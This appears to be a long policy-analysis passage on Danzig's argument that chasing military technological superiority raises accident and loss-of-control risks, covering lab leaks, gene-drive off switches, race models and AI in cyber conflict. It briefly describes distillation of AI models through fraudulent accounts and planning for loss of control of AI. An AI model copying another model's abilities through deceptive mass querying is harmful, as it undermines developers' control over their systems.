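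Like cyber weapons, AI models are software that people can steal. A model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

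A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method developers call distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These accusations come from competitors, but if they are accurate, proliferation followed innovation so closely that the original models were still on sale when they were copied. The owner of a model can at least respond to distillation by closing the accounts.

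Many developers publish their models' weights. Chinese companies have done so with some of their best models, although CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a change. Once the weights are public, the developer can do less to limit the damage than the NSA could in 2017. The NSA could warn Microsoft, and Microsoft could fix Windows, but no vendor can issue a patch that makes everyone's copy of a model less capable. A copy becomes less useful as newer models appear, but it remains just as good at finding flaws in old, unpatched software.

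## Pathogens that left the laboratory

In his summary for CNAS, Danzig lists pathogens first among the things that other countries might release by accident and that "could become as much our problem as theirs". According to Reichberg (2024), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, he also likens cyber weapons and AI to biological weapons, which can harm friend and foe alike once they are loose. A biological virus copies itself, as Stuxnet did, but a software patch can't protect people from it.

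Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 killed people. The count doesn't give an accident rate, because the number of unreported leaks is unknown. But investigators have reconstructed two military accidents, one Soviet and one American, in enough detail to test Danzig's argument.

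### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In the 1970s the Soviet military produced anthrax spores at Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mostly affects grazing animals, but people who inhale the spores can die within days of falling ill. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons, so the Soviet programme was secret.

According to Dhawan and colleagues, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran as usual for several hours. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) also cites local sources who blamed filter maintenance. The scientists who traced the outbreak left the cause open. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths, while Statecraft's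 *How to Catch a Lab Leak* gives a range of 66 to 300.

Senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell the city's officials. Doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, and confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and put up posters warning people about it. Police shot stray dogs, and the KGB seized the hospital records. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, which would have made sense if families had shared bad meat, but the spores had blown over everyone downwind. Vaccination in the worst-affected district began in mid-April. At least 27 of the 66 people on Meselson and colleagues' list first fell ill after 11 April, so an honest warning on the day of the release might have saved many of them.

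American intelligence agencies suspected an accident. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA brought in, was sceptical at first, according to the National Security Archive. When two Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, his group found it plausible but wanted more evidence. The group reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

With the hospital records gone, the team relied on gravestones, interviews with relatives, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of the dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They mapped where 66 victims, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that started at Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

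Five men who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes at a base next to Compound 19, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. According to airport records, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of the month. From this evidence, Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores escaped that Monday. They estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

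The accident supports Danzig's claim that seeking a military advantage can endanger the country that seeks it, and the threat of retaliation would not have prevented it. It does not support his emphasis on complex and novel technology, since an air filter is a simple device and Sahl and colleagues found no sign of genetic engineering when they sequenced the bacterium from two victims' tissue. The harm also stayed inside the Soviet Union, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

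### Dugway, 2015

The American accident happened in a defensive programme at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which grew anthrax, irradiated it with gamma rays to kill it, and shipped the spores to laboratories working on protection against biological attack. On 22 May 2015 a private company reported live spores in its sample. Dugway retested the 33 batches it still had of the 86 it had made since 2004, and found live spores in 17. It had nothing left to test from the other 53. It had sent material from the 17 live batches to 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). The Government Accountability Office put the number of live shipments at 575.

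Radiation failed to kill the spores partly because nobody knew how much was enough. Scientists had little data on how resistance varies with the strain, purity and concentration of the spores, and each military laboratory followed its own procedure.

Dugway tested every batch afterwards and issued what it called a death certificate. But a test uses up the spores it examines, so a laboratory can check only part of a batch. In a hypothetical batch with ten live spores, testing a random 5 per cent would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Some spores may also have been too damaged to grow during the test and then repaired themselves in storage. The Army could not say whether the improved test of 2015 would have detected them when they were fresh.

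The regulations did not account for this uncertainty. A laboratory had to register with the government if it held a single live spore, but not if it held only dead ones. Many recipients therefore relied on a certificate that no practical test could fully justify.

Officials disagreed about who was at fault. The Army's chief initially saw no human error, according to Scientific American's *No Human Error Seen in Anthrax Mishap, U.S. Army Chief Says*. In July, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called the shipments "a massive institutional failure", as CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported. The Army's inquiry finished in December and found no individual or institution directly responsible, but it named twelve people the Army should consider holding accountable: five leaders, four people with oversight duties and three technicians.

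The inquiry described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008. Dugway's leaders had played down earlier mishaps or blamed them on outsiders, so their superiors missed warnings, much as Sandia's engineers had when the Air Force stopped reporting every bomb accident to them. Some staff had manipulated documents used to certify batches as dead. Inspectors came only every two or three years and did not review how Dugway produced the spores. But the inquiry could not blame the shipments on this misconduct, because the science was so weak that careful staff might also have sent out live spores.

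The Army concluded that the shipments never put the public at risk, and the concentrations of live spores were low. Danzig expects other countries to have less ambitious safety standards than the United States, but the shipments continued for more than a decade under American standards.

### The influenza that returned in 1977

In May 1977 H1N1, a type of influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier, began to spread in north-eastern China. It soon reached the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. It mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to it before 1957.

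The virus's genes were almost identical to those of samples from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so two decades of circulation should have changed them a great deal. This match is strong evidence that somebody had kept the virus in a freezer. The natural explanations are much weaker. Some scientists proposed that the virus had lain dormant in an animal. A 2006 paper suggested that migratory birds had carried it from Siberian lakes, but critics showed in 2008 that the virus in the lake samples had come from a laboratory.

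It is less clear how the virus got out. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident, or from a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus that can still multiply. Many of the 1977 samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait associated with live-vaccine research, although others were not. The timing also fits a vaccine trial. A 1976 outbreak of H1N1 at Fort Dix, an American army base, had renewed interest in vaccines. In April 1976, experts at a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution with live H1N1 vaccines, because they had heard that several researchers outside Western Europe were planning them (*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*).

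Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that any virus had escaped, and nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* therefore calls the frozen-virus theories unconfirmed. That seems too cautious about whether the virus had been frozen, but fair about the rest of the theories. There is also no good evidence that the virus came from a military programme, so the case is better evidence about laboratories in general than about the pursuit of military superiority.

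### Why biology strains Danzig's remedies

Danzig wants designs that do less damage when they fail, better planning for accidents, and cooperation with rivals. Pathogens make all three harder. Keeping less anthrax in a building limits how many people a leak can infect, but a smaller stock of influenza gives much less protection, since one infected worker can start an epidemic. Contingency plans also have to cover leaks in countries where the planners have no authority, since even perfectly run American laboratories would not have kept American teenagers from catching the virus in 1977.

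Secrecy also delays the response. Soviet doctors first discussed the Sverdlovsk outbreak with American scientists nine years after it happened, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted after thirteen years that the military was to blame. An agreement to report accidents would have required Moscow to reveal that it was breaking a treaty. Dhawan and colleagues write that Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin for the 1977 influenza because they wanted to work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues during the Cold War.

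### Safe Genes and the search for an off switch

Danzig's main technical hope for biology is Safe Genes, a programme that DARPA started in 2017. DARPA planned to spend $65 million over four years on seven research teams, none of which would release organisms into the environment, according to its *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017). Breaking Defense gives one example of the genetic switches DARPA was looking for, which is inserted genes that suppress the other altered genes when triggered by a particular enzyme.

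Much of the work concerned CRISPR, a gene-editing method in which a guide molecule leads a cutting protein, often Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA. DARPA was particularly interested in gene drives. A parent normally passes an inserted gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive includes its own editing system, which cuts the matching chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A drive can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. It might eliminate the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, but it would be hard to stop after an accidental release.

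One kind of off switch is an anti-CRISPR protein, which stops the editor from cutting. DARPA's *Safe Genes Tool Kit Takes Shape* (2019) reports that the teams had used such proteins to block or reduce editing in human cells. Other teams worked on gene drives that fade out or that spread only when enough of a population carries them. One team found that a newer type of editor, which scientists had hoped would be more precise, was unexpectedly altering RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. The team then redesigned the editor to do this much less.

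In an experiment at Imperial College London, such a switch stopped a gene drive from wiping out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. Taxiarchi, Beaghton and colleagues gave mosquitoes a gene for an anti-CRISPR protein (*A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread*, 2021). When a mosquito had both this gene and a drive, only about half of its offspring inherited the drive. They then set up four cages of 600 mosquitoes, half of them carrying a drive that reduces female fertility. Two cages had no males with the anti-CRISPR gene, and their populations died out after 6 and 11 generations. In the other two, males with the gene made up a fifth of the mosquitoes, and the populations survived all 16 generations.

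But the protein restrained the drive without eliminating it. From the third generation on, about 87 per cent of the mosquitoes in the surviving cages carried the drive, and by the end egg output in those cages had fallen to 27 and 43 per cent of the first generation's. The protected males were also in the cages from the start, whereas after a real accident somebody would first have to discover the drive and breed enough males to release.

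Evolution can also disable a kill switch. Bisson (2025), in *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, discusses an experiment by Lamb and colleagues on yeast with such a switch. Without camphor, which the yeast would be unlikely to find outside the laboratory, it produced a toxin and died. Some cells mutated and survived, even in strains with several copies of the switch. The US National Institutes of Health suggests that fewer than one cell in 100 million should escape. A litre of dense yeast culture can contain 100 billion cells, so even that standard would allow up to a thousand escapes.

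In 2024 DARPA began a successor programme to find substances that block many kinds of gene editor, and to do so quickly when new editors appear (*Safely Inhibiting Gene Editors*). These tools would not have helped in 1977 or at Sverdlovsk. Anti-CRISPR proteins stop gene editors, and the Sverdlovsk anthrax was an ordinary strain that contained no gene editor. A government that makes a biological weapon also has little reason to build in a way to disable it that its enemy might discover.

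### AI, accidents and misuse

In September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for new viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. They had to make the viruses to find out which would work, so this is the kind of novel and opaque technology that Danzig had in mind. They also took a precaution at the design stage, as he recommends, by excluding viruses that infect people and other animals from the AI's original training data.

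However, most AI policy on biology is about deliberate misuse. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. This gives some reassurance, but models have improved a lot since then, so the result may already be out of date.

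CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* points out that pathogens can already do harm without AI. American policy on risky pathogen research is older than current AI models, and it too has often concentrated on misuse. After two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, a federal advisory board asked them to delay publication because it feared someone would use the details to make a weapon. In 2012 influenza researchers paused such work for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months (*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*). A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow approved practices, according to the Pandora Report (2024).

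In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible until a new policy was ready. The order also called for a replacement for the 2024 framework. Both were due that year, but neither appeared by its deadline.

Screening DNA buyers would not have prevented the Dugway shipments, because the Army was sending spores to laboratories it had chosen. Nor would it have helped at Sverdlovsk, where the staff worked for the state. Better filters do little to stop a terrorist. Renee Wegrzyn, who managed Safe Genes, saw more overlap between preparing for accidents and preparing for attacks. She said that being prepared for accidents would get DARPA "80 percent there" in dealing with an attack, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*. That is plausible for detection and treatment,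 which a country needs whatever the cause of an outbreak, but less so for off switches, since an attacker who knows about a switch can try to design around it. Cancelling a dangerous experiment removes the risks of both accident and attack, but gives up whatever the experiment might have taught about defence.

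## Whether a technological lead makes accidents more likely

Danzig's central inference is that progress towards superiority raises the risk of losing control, because other countries copy what the leader builds and then handle it less carefully. As a hypothetical example, suppose one country has a dangerous technology and a 0.1 per cent chance of a grave accident each year. Over ten years, its chance of at least one is about 1 per cent. If eight more countries have the technology for the same ten years, each with a 0.3 per cent chance a year, the chance that at least one of the nine has a grave accident is about 22 per cent, or 1 − (0.999¹⁰ × 0.997⁸⁰).

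More than half of the increase comes from the newcomers' lower standards. If the newcomers were as careful as the leader, the combined figure would be about 9 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that accident rates stay constant and that accidents are independent. If every country halved its rate each year as it gained experience, the total would be only about 5 per cent. Countries that copied the same software might share a flaw and fail together. That would make a decade with no accidents more likely, but a decade that had any would tend to have more of them.

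Danzig's argument depends most on the assumption that the leader's work causes the others to follow. If the other eight would have got the technology at the same time anyway, the leader adds less than one percentage point to the total. If its work only gives them the technology two years sooner, it adds about 5 points, including its own accidents. The cyber weapons and aircraft that other countries copied suggest that a leader's influence on timing varies greatly.

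There is some evidence that safety standards differ between rivals. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) writes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. He attributes the US submarine force's very few accidents to strict procedures.

### A model of two rivals in a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out when a state will deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. Two states compete for a decisive advantage, which goes to the first to deploy the technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of each round, a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up a level.

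In each round, a state can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2 up, a weaker version it understands better. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. He let American commanders in Europe use them on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded, because they might lose contact with him. He knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

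A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly. If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more powerful version goes first, or the order is random if the versions are equally powerful. The other state deploys only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its deployments never fail or cause a disaster.

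A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. It measures how badly a state wants to avoid losing to this rival. For example, Britain would mind an American victory much less than Russia would. Because *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Both would also prefer a race that never ends to losing.

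A laggard may still have reason to be reckless. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with an enmity of 0.9 and the other settings taken from one of the paper's charts. Each state has a 1 per cent chance of moving up a level in each round. If the laggard deploys, it has a 3 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and an 86 per cent chance of neither.

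The laggard prefers deploying to waiting, even though deploying is more likely to cause a disaster than a win. If it kept trying until something happened, and the leader did nothing, it would win 3 times out of 14 and cause a disaster the other 11 times, for an average payoff of −11/14, or about −0.79. If it waits, it will almost certainly lose, for a payoff of −0.9. The full solution, which accounts for the leader's moves and the laggard's small chance of catching up, gives almost the same answer: the laggard deploys if enmity is above about 0.79.

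Solving the model for this case and some variations gives the following risks over the whole race:

| Position of the second state | What it does | Chance the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One level behind, enmity 0.9 | Deploys at once | 41% |
| Level with its rival at level 2, enmity 0.9 | Deploys the safer version | 7% |
| One level behind, enmity 0.5 | Waits | 7% |
| One level behind, enmity 0.9, but with a 1% chance of winning per attempt | Waits | 8% |
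| Any position, once its rival has reached level 3 | Cannot cause a disaster before its rival wins | 0% |

In the first four rows, the other state uses its safer version throughout. (In the fourth, that version also works slightly less often.)

Stafford and colleagues prove a more general rule for when a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The rule depends on the product of enmity and the chance that a level-1 version ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. If this product is no more than twice the disaster risk of the safer version, nobody deploys before reaching level 3, and there is no risk. Above that value, a tie is more dangerous than a gap until the product passes a second threshold, after which a gap is more dangerous. In the first row, the product is 0.9 × 0.14, or 0.126, which is above the second threshold of about 0.11 here. The proof assumes that the safer version is very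 safe, that the most powerful one is moderately dangerous, and that progress is either slow enough or fast enough.

The first row strongly supports Danzig. The leader behaves carefully, yet the race has a 41 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that harms the leader too. The laggard causes more than nine-tenths of that risk. With other settings, the leader also becomes more reckless because it wants to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

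The fourth and fifth rows are evidence against Danzig, since a bigger lead makes the race much safer. A laggard with almost no chance of winning has little reason to gamble. A lead is most dangerous when a desperate rival thinks it can still overcome it, and a country can avoid that situation either by pulling further ahead or by letting its rival catch up. Greater enmity, by contrast, never makes the race safer.

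The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that level 3 is perfectly safe. When Stafford and colleagues dropped that assumption, a large lead was more dangerous than a small one or a tie if enmity was high and the laggard's technology worked well enough. Otherwise, a large lead was the safest position. The assumption matters because Danzig doubts that anyone fully masters such technologies.

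The model also leaves out copying, the mechanism Danzig cares about most. Each state learns at its own rate, so nothing the leader does helps the laggard catch up. The game ends when one state wins, so it excludes accidents that happen later, when the winner and its imitators have the technology. The model therefore supports his conclusion because of haste rather than copying. It cannot show whether American research makes dangerous technology spread sooner.

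Real rivals also don't know exactly who is ahead. Stafford and colleagues write that American physicists worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculation behind this fear turned out to be flawed, but the physicists remained uneasy until the first test. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, but Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test took place in July 1945.

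### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Danzig wants designers to do more to limit the damage when systems fail. In the model, this can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer.

In another of the paper's examples, enmity is only 0.3 and the technology succeeds more often. If the most powerful version has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster when a state tries it, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both use the safer version if the laggard catches up. The total risk over the race is about 4 per cent. If safety research reduces the most powerful version's chance of disaster to 16 per cent, both states deploy that version immediately, and the total risk rises to about 17 per cent. Even if research reduced the chance to 6 per cent, the total risk would be about 6 per cent, still higher than the original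 4 per cent.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, which governments might decide are safe enough to use while they are still quite dangerous. The effect is weaker between bitter rivals, who are more likely to deploy the dangerous version anyway, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Danzig was writing about the United States, Russia and China, so this objection is less serious for his report than it would be for advice to friendly countries.

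Games with human players also suggest that races are dangerous. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people acted out possible futures for AI. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. This is fairly weak evidence, since the players had nothing real to lose and the findings rest on the experiences of the people who ran the games.

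### The case for staying ahead

A country with a large lead has time to be careful. If its nearest rival is two years behind, it can spend a year on testing and still be first. Anthropic had some of this freedom in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview so that software companies could repair flaws first. If a competitor had been about to release a similar model, the delay would have hurt Anthropic more and protected the public less.

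A leader may also have more influence over how others use a technology. Scharre wrote in 2021 that the United States had done more than any other country to promote norms for the responsible use of military AI. Rivals have more reason to study the practices of a country whose weapons they want to match, though they can copy its weapons without copying its safety tests.

Falling behind also carries risks. In the Atlantic Council's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019), a former US defence secretary warned that giving up leadership in AI would endanger the international order that the United States supports. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely achieved much strategically, mainly because they need scarce experts, and he expects AI to ease that shortage. A country without good AI defences could then face attacks that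 its rivals previously lacked the people to carry out.

The model provides another argument for staying ahead. If the United States fell behind a rival it feared, it would be the country tempted to deploy too early. American superiority reduces that temptation for the United States but may increase it for China or Russia.

These are good arguments for having a lead, but they assume that the leader will use it to be careful, and American history gives reason to doubt that. Stafford and colleagues cite Danzig's report to show how dangerous the rapid shift from biplanes to jets was during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The country was fighting a war, so some of the haste was surely justified.

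There was less excuse for rushing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, because no other country was close to fielding one. The lead still did not make the programme cautious. Scharre describes four crashes during the aircraft's development, which killed 30 American service members. Because of schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

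Slow development doesn't guarantee safety either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can be slow overall and still rush the parts that matter for safety. He wants the United States to keep competing in AI, but to test its systems properly and avoid talking about an "AI arms race", because such talk encourages others to take shortcuts. Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argued that the belief in a race was more dangerous than falling behind.

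Such beliefs matter because officials are unlikely to use a lead they don't think they have. In 2025 Rear Admiral Dennis Velez, then acting deputy commander of US Cyber Command, said the Pentagon could no longer assume it had the edge in anything it did, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Can No Longer Assume Superiority in Digital Warfare, Officials Warn* (2025).

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers a way to reconcile safety with competition. It argues that countries should compete for the net benefits of AI over many years, meaning its gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that recovers quickly from accidents can beat one with better technology. This is close to Danzig's advice on resilience, but it presents resilience as a way to win. The argument is persuasive for a long economic competition, but less so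 where a brief lead could decide the outcome.

### Danzig's call for speed in 2025

In July 2025 Danzig argued for acting on such a brief lead. His paper for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*, urged the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. He told ChinaTalk that the department knew AI mattered but needed to "get out of bed".

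He argues that AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, so whoever has a new capability first gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". The leader can repair its own systems before an enemy exploits their flaws. It can also plant hidden code in the enemy's systems and threaten to activate it as a deterrent. The advantage is perishable because competitors catch up fast, and he gives the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as examples. He thinks people tend to exaggerate the gaps between countries, but that even a short lead can be critical if the country ahead knows how to use it. AI that improves itself might let a leader extend its lead, though he finds that possibility hard to weigh.

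Danzig thinks the Pentagon is badly placed to use a short lead. Too few of its senior people understand AI in depth. Military staff spend two or three years at Cyber Command and then return to their main careers, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each put their own kind of warfare first. He also thinks officials use the prospect of superintelligence as an excuse to wait, when they should be planning on a timescale of months and years.

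In the interview, Danzig still worries about error. He imagines that an attack arrives when the United States and an opponent both have AI systems for cyberattacks. He would not know whether it was deliberate, a malfunction, or the equivalent of a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and he asks how people would respond. He also says competition can lead to "all kinds of bad acts", although he thinks having competitors is probably good for humanity in the long run because they limit what the United States can do.

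Danzig's doubts about human control had, if anything, grown. He says a president might have 30 minutes to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack, but the satellites and models that report the missiles may already have largely determined that decision.

Danzig's 2025 argument mostly adds to his 2018 report. Both rest on his belief that rivals quickly copy an innovation. In 2018 he concluded that a lead creates dangers for its owner, and in 2025 he reached the compatible conclusion that the owner should use the lead before it disappears.

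They are most compatible when the task is repairing software. Existing software can no longer be secured at the design stage, the approach the 2018 report advised, and waiting leaves its flaws open for longer. Repairing one's own computers also threatens nobody, so it gives rivals little reason to take risks.

Planting code in an enemy's systems is much harder to reconcile with the 2018 report. The code has to stay hidden, do nothing until someone activates it, and then work on a system that its owner keeps changing. If the enemy finds it, the code looks like preparation for an attack. An advantage that will soon disappear also gives each side a reason to move first, as the mobilisation plans did in 1914. Danzig presents such code as a deterrent, but he stressed in 2018 that deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents.

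Fast repairs can go wrong too. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that rapidly deployed AI security tools may create new weaknesses in the systems they are supposed to defend. It also says defenders may gain a lasting advantage, because they can use AI with a much fuller view of their own networks than attackers have. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), CNAS argues that neither attack nor defence is bound to benefit more, because governments and companies can influence which tools people develop and use.

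In the interview, Danzig talks far more about speed than about testing. He does mention formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. A DARPA experiment used them to protect a helicopter against hackers. He had described it only briefly in the paper and wished he had given it more time. Formal methods can find whole classes of error before anyone relies on the software, but they can't show that the specification itself is right.

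By April 2026, Cyber Command was trying to combine speed with control. *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports that the command was testing different levels of human oversight for its AI tools and had ruled out fully autonomous use. Former military leaders and people in the industry thought the bigger challenge was putting AI models to use quickly. On Danzig's view of human control, requiring a person's approval is only modestly reassuring.

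## Questions to ask before building, and agreements with rivals

A person who must approve an AI tool's action steps in just before the tool acts. Most of the remedies Danzig proposes apply earlier, while engineers can still change the design, or afterwards, to limit the damage.

In his summary for CNAS, Danzig asks the military to put some of the effort it now devotes to enemies into planning for mistakes. A headquarters that rehearses a Chinese cyberattack on American power stations could also rehearse what to do after an American worm shuts down a Chinese power station by mistake. The staff would have to decide who calls Beijing, how much to admit, and whether to send instructions for removing the worm. They can settle most of this without knowing which accident will happen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers officials tools for making similar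 preparations for a loss of control of AI.

Danzig also wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to judge a design partly by how it fails. A system that its crew can restart within an hour may be a better buy than one that fails half as often but takes a month to repair. He told Breaking Defense that the military should make extensive use of red teams, groups that attack a plan or machine as an enemy would. Red teams also bring an outside view to designers who have come to agree with one another.

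Danzig considers it most demanding to help opponents keep control of their own technology, through agreed reporting of accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. Officials have shown little interest in this kind of work. In 2021 a national commission on AI and security published 756 pages of advice for the American government. According to the Arms Control Association, four of those pages covered ways to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

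### Six questions at IARPA

Danzig's report reproduces a checklist from Jason Matheny, an economist who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018. Programme managers there already had to answer the Heilmeier questions, which George Heilmeier wrote when he was director of DARPA in the 1970s. These cover what a programme is trying to do, what is new about it, who would care, what it would cost and how to tell whether it is working. Matheny thought they neglected how competitors would respond, so he added six more. In paraphrase:

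1. How long would a major rival take to make a weapon of this technology once it knew about it? How long would a terrorist group as well funded as al-Qaeda was in the 2000s take?
2. If the technology leaked, or somebody stole or copied it, would the United States wish it had never developed it? Would any advantage of being first last?
3. How might foreign intelligence agencies misread the programme, and what would make that less likely?
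4. Can defences come before the offensive capability, or at least alongside it?
5. Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
6. What could a red team do to help answer these questions, and whose verdict would the manager respect?

Matheny gave his reasons in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. He would assume at least a 10 per cent chance that somebody steals a given classified technology. He thinks officials tend to be more confident because they work among guards, gates and special rooms, and the inconvenience of these measures feels like protection to them. If an agency has ten such secrets, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of theft, it has about a 35 per cent chance of keeping them all.

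He also worried about the security dilemma, in which one country's preparations alarm another and prompt it to arm. A rival that hears about a research programme may assume it is meant to produce a new offensive weapon, whatever its real purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose an American agency proposes an AI system that finds flaws in software so that manufacturers can fix them. DARPA's 2025 contest produced such systems.

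The manager first has to estimate how long a rival would need to weaponise the system. It would need little modification, because finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it. A country with strong AI companies that had only heard about the system might need some months to build its own, but one that stole a working copy could use it within days. Matheny's wording does not distinguish between these cases. The gap is even wider for terrorists, who probably could not develop such a system but might run a stolen one on rented computers.

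Whether the agency would regret a theft depends heavily on how fast people install repairs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system finds 1,000 serious flaws in American software, and every two months owners repair half of those that remain. A thief who got the list after two months could exploit 500 flaws, but after a year only about 16 would be left. So finding the flaws first can still help defenders after the list is stolen. But a thief who also stole the system could search new software for new flaws, and the United States has a lot to lose because it depends so heavily on computers.

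Foreign intelligence agencies would reasonably suspect the programme, given how long the NSA kept the EternalBlue flaw from Microsoft. The American government could put a civilian department in charge and promise to report every flaw to the manufacturer within a fixed number of days. Outsiders would see the repairs but could not tell whether the department was holding some flaws back. If the Pentagon followed Danzig's 2025 advice to plant code in opponents' systems, the agencies' suspicion would be correct.

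The agency could put defence first by having the system write a fix for each flaw, and by giving software makers access before giving it to any military unit that carries out attacks. This helps, though attackers can learn from every published fix where the flaw was. In 2023, Matheny said on the United States Studies Centre's *Synthetic biotech, DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation* that it was unclear whether AI favoured attack or defence in cyberspace.

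To make theft harder, the agency could keep the model on a few guarded computers and release only the repairs. One red team could then try to steal the model, while another received a copy and used it against a replica of an American hospital's network. Matheny wants people on such teams who sincerely try to break the technology and are not friends with the programme manager. He told Statecraft that research agencies often pay independent centres to test whether a programme works, but do not typically ask them to play an enemy who has stolen it. He explained that people who have spent years and a lot of money building something are not keen to find out how it breaks. This is believable, although he had an interest in the idea because RAND, which he was running by then, is one of those independent centres.

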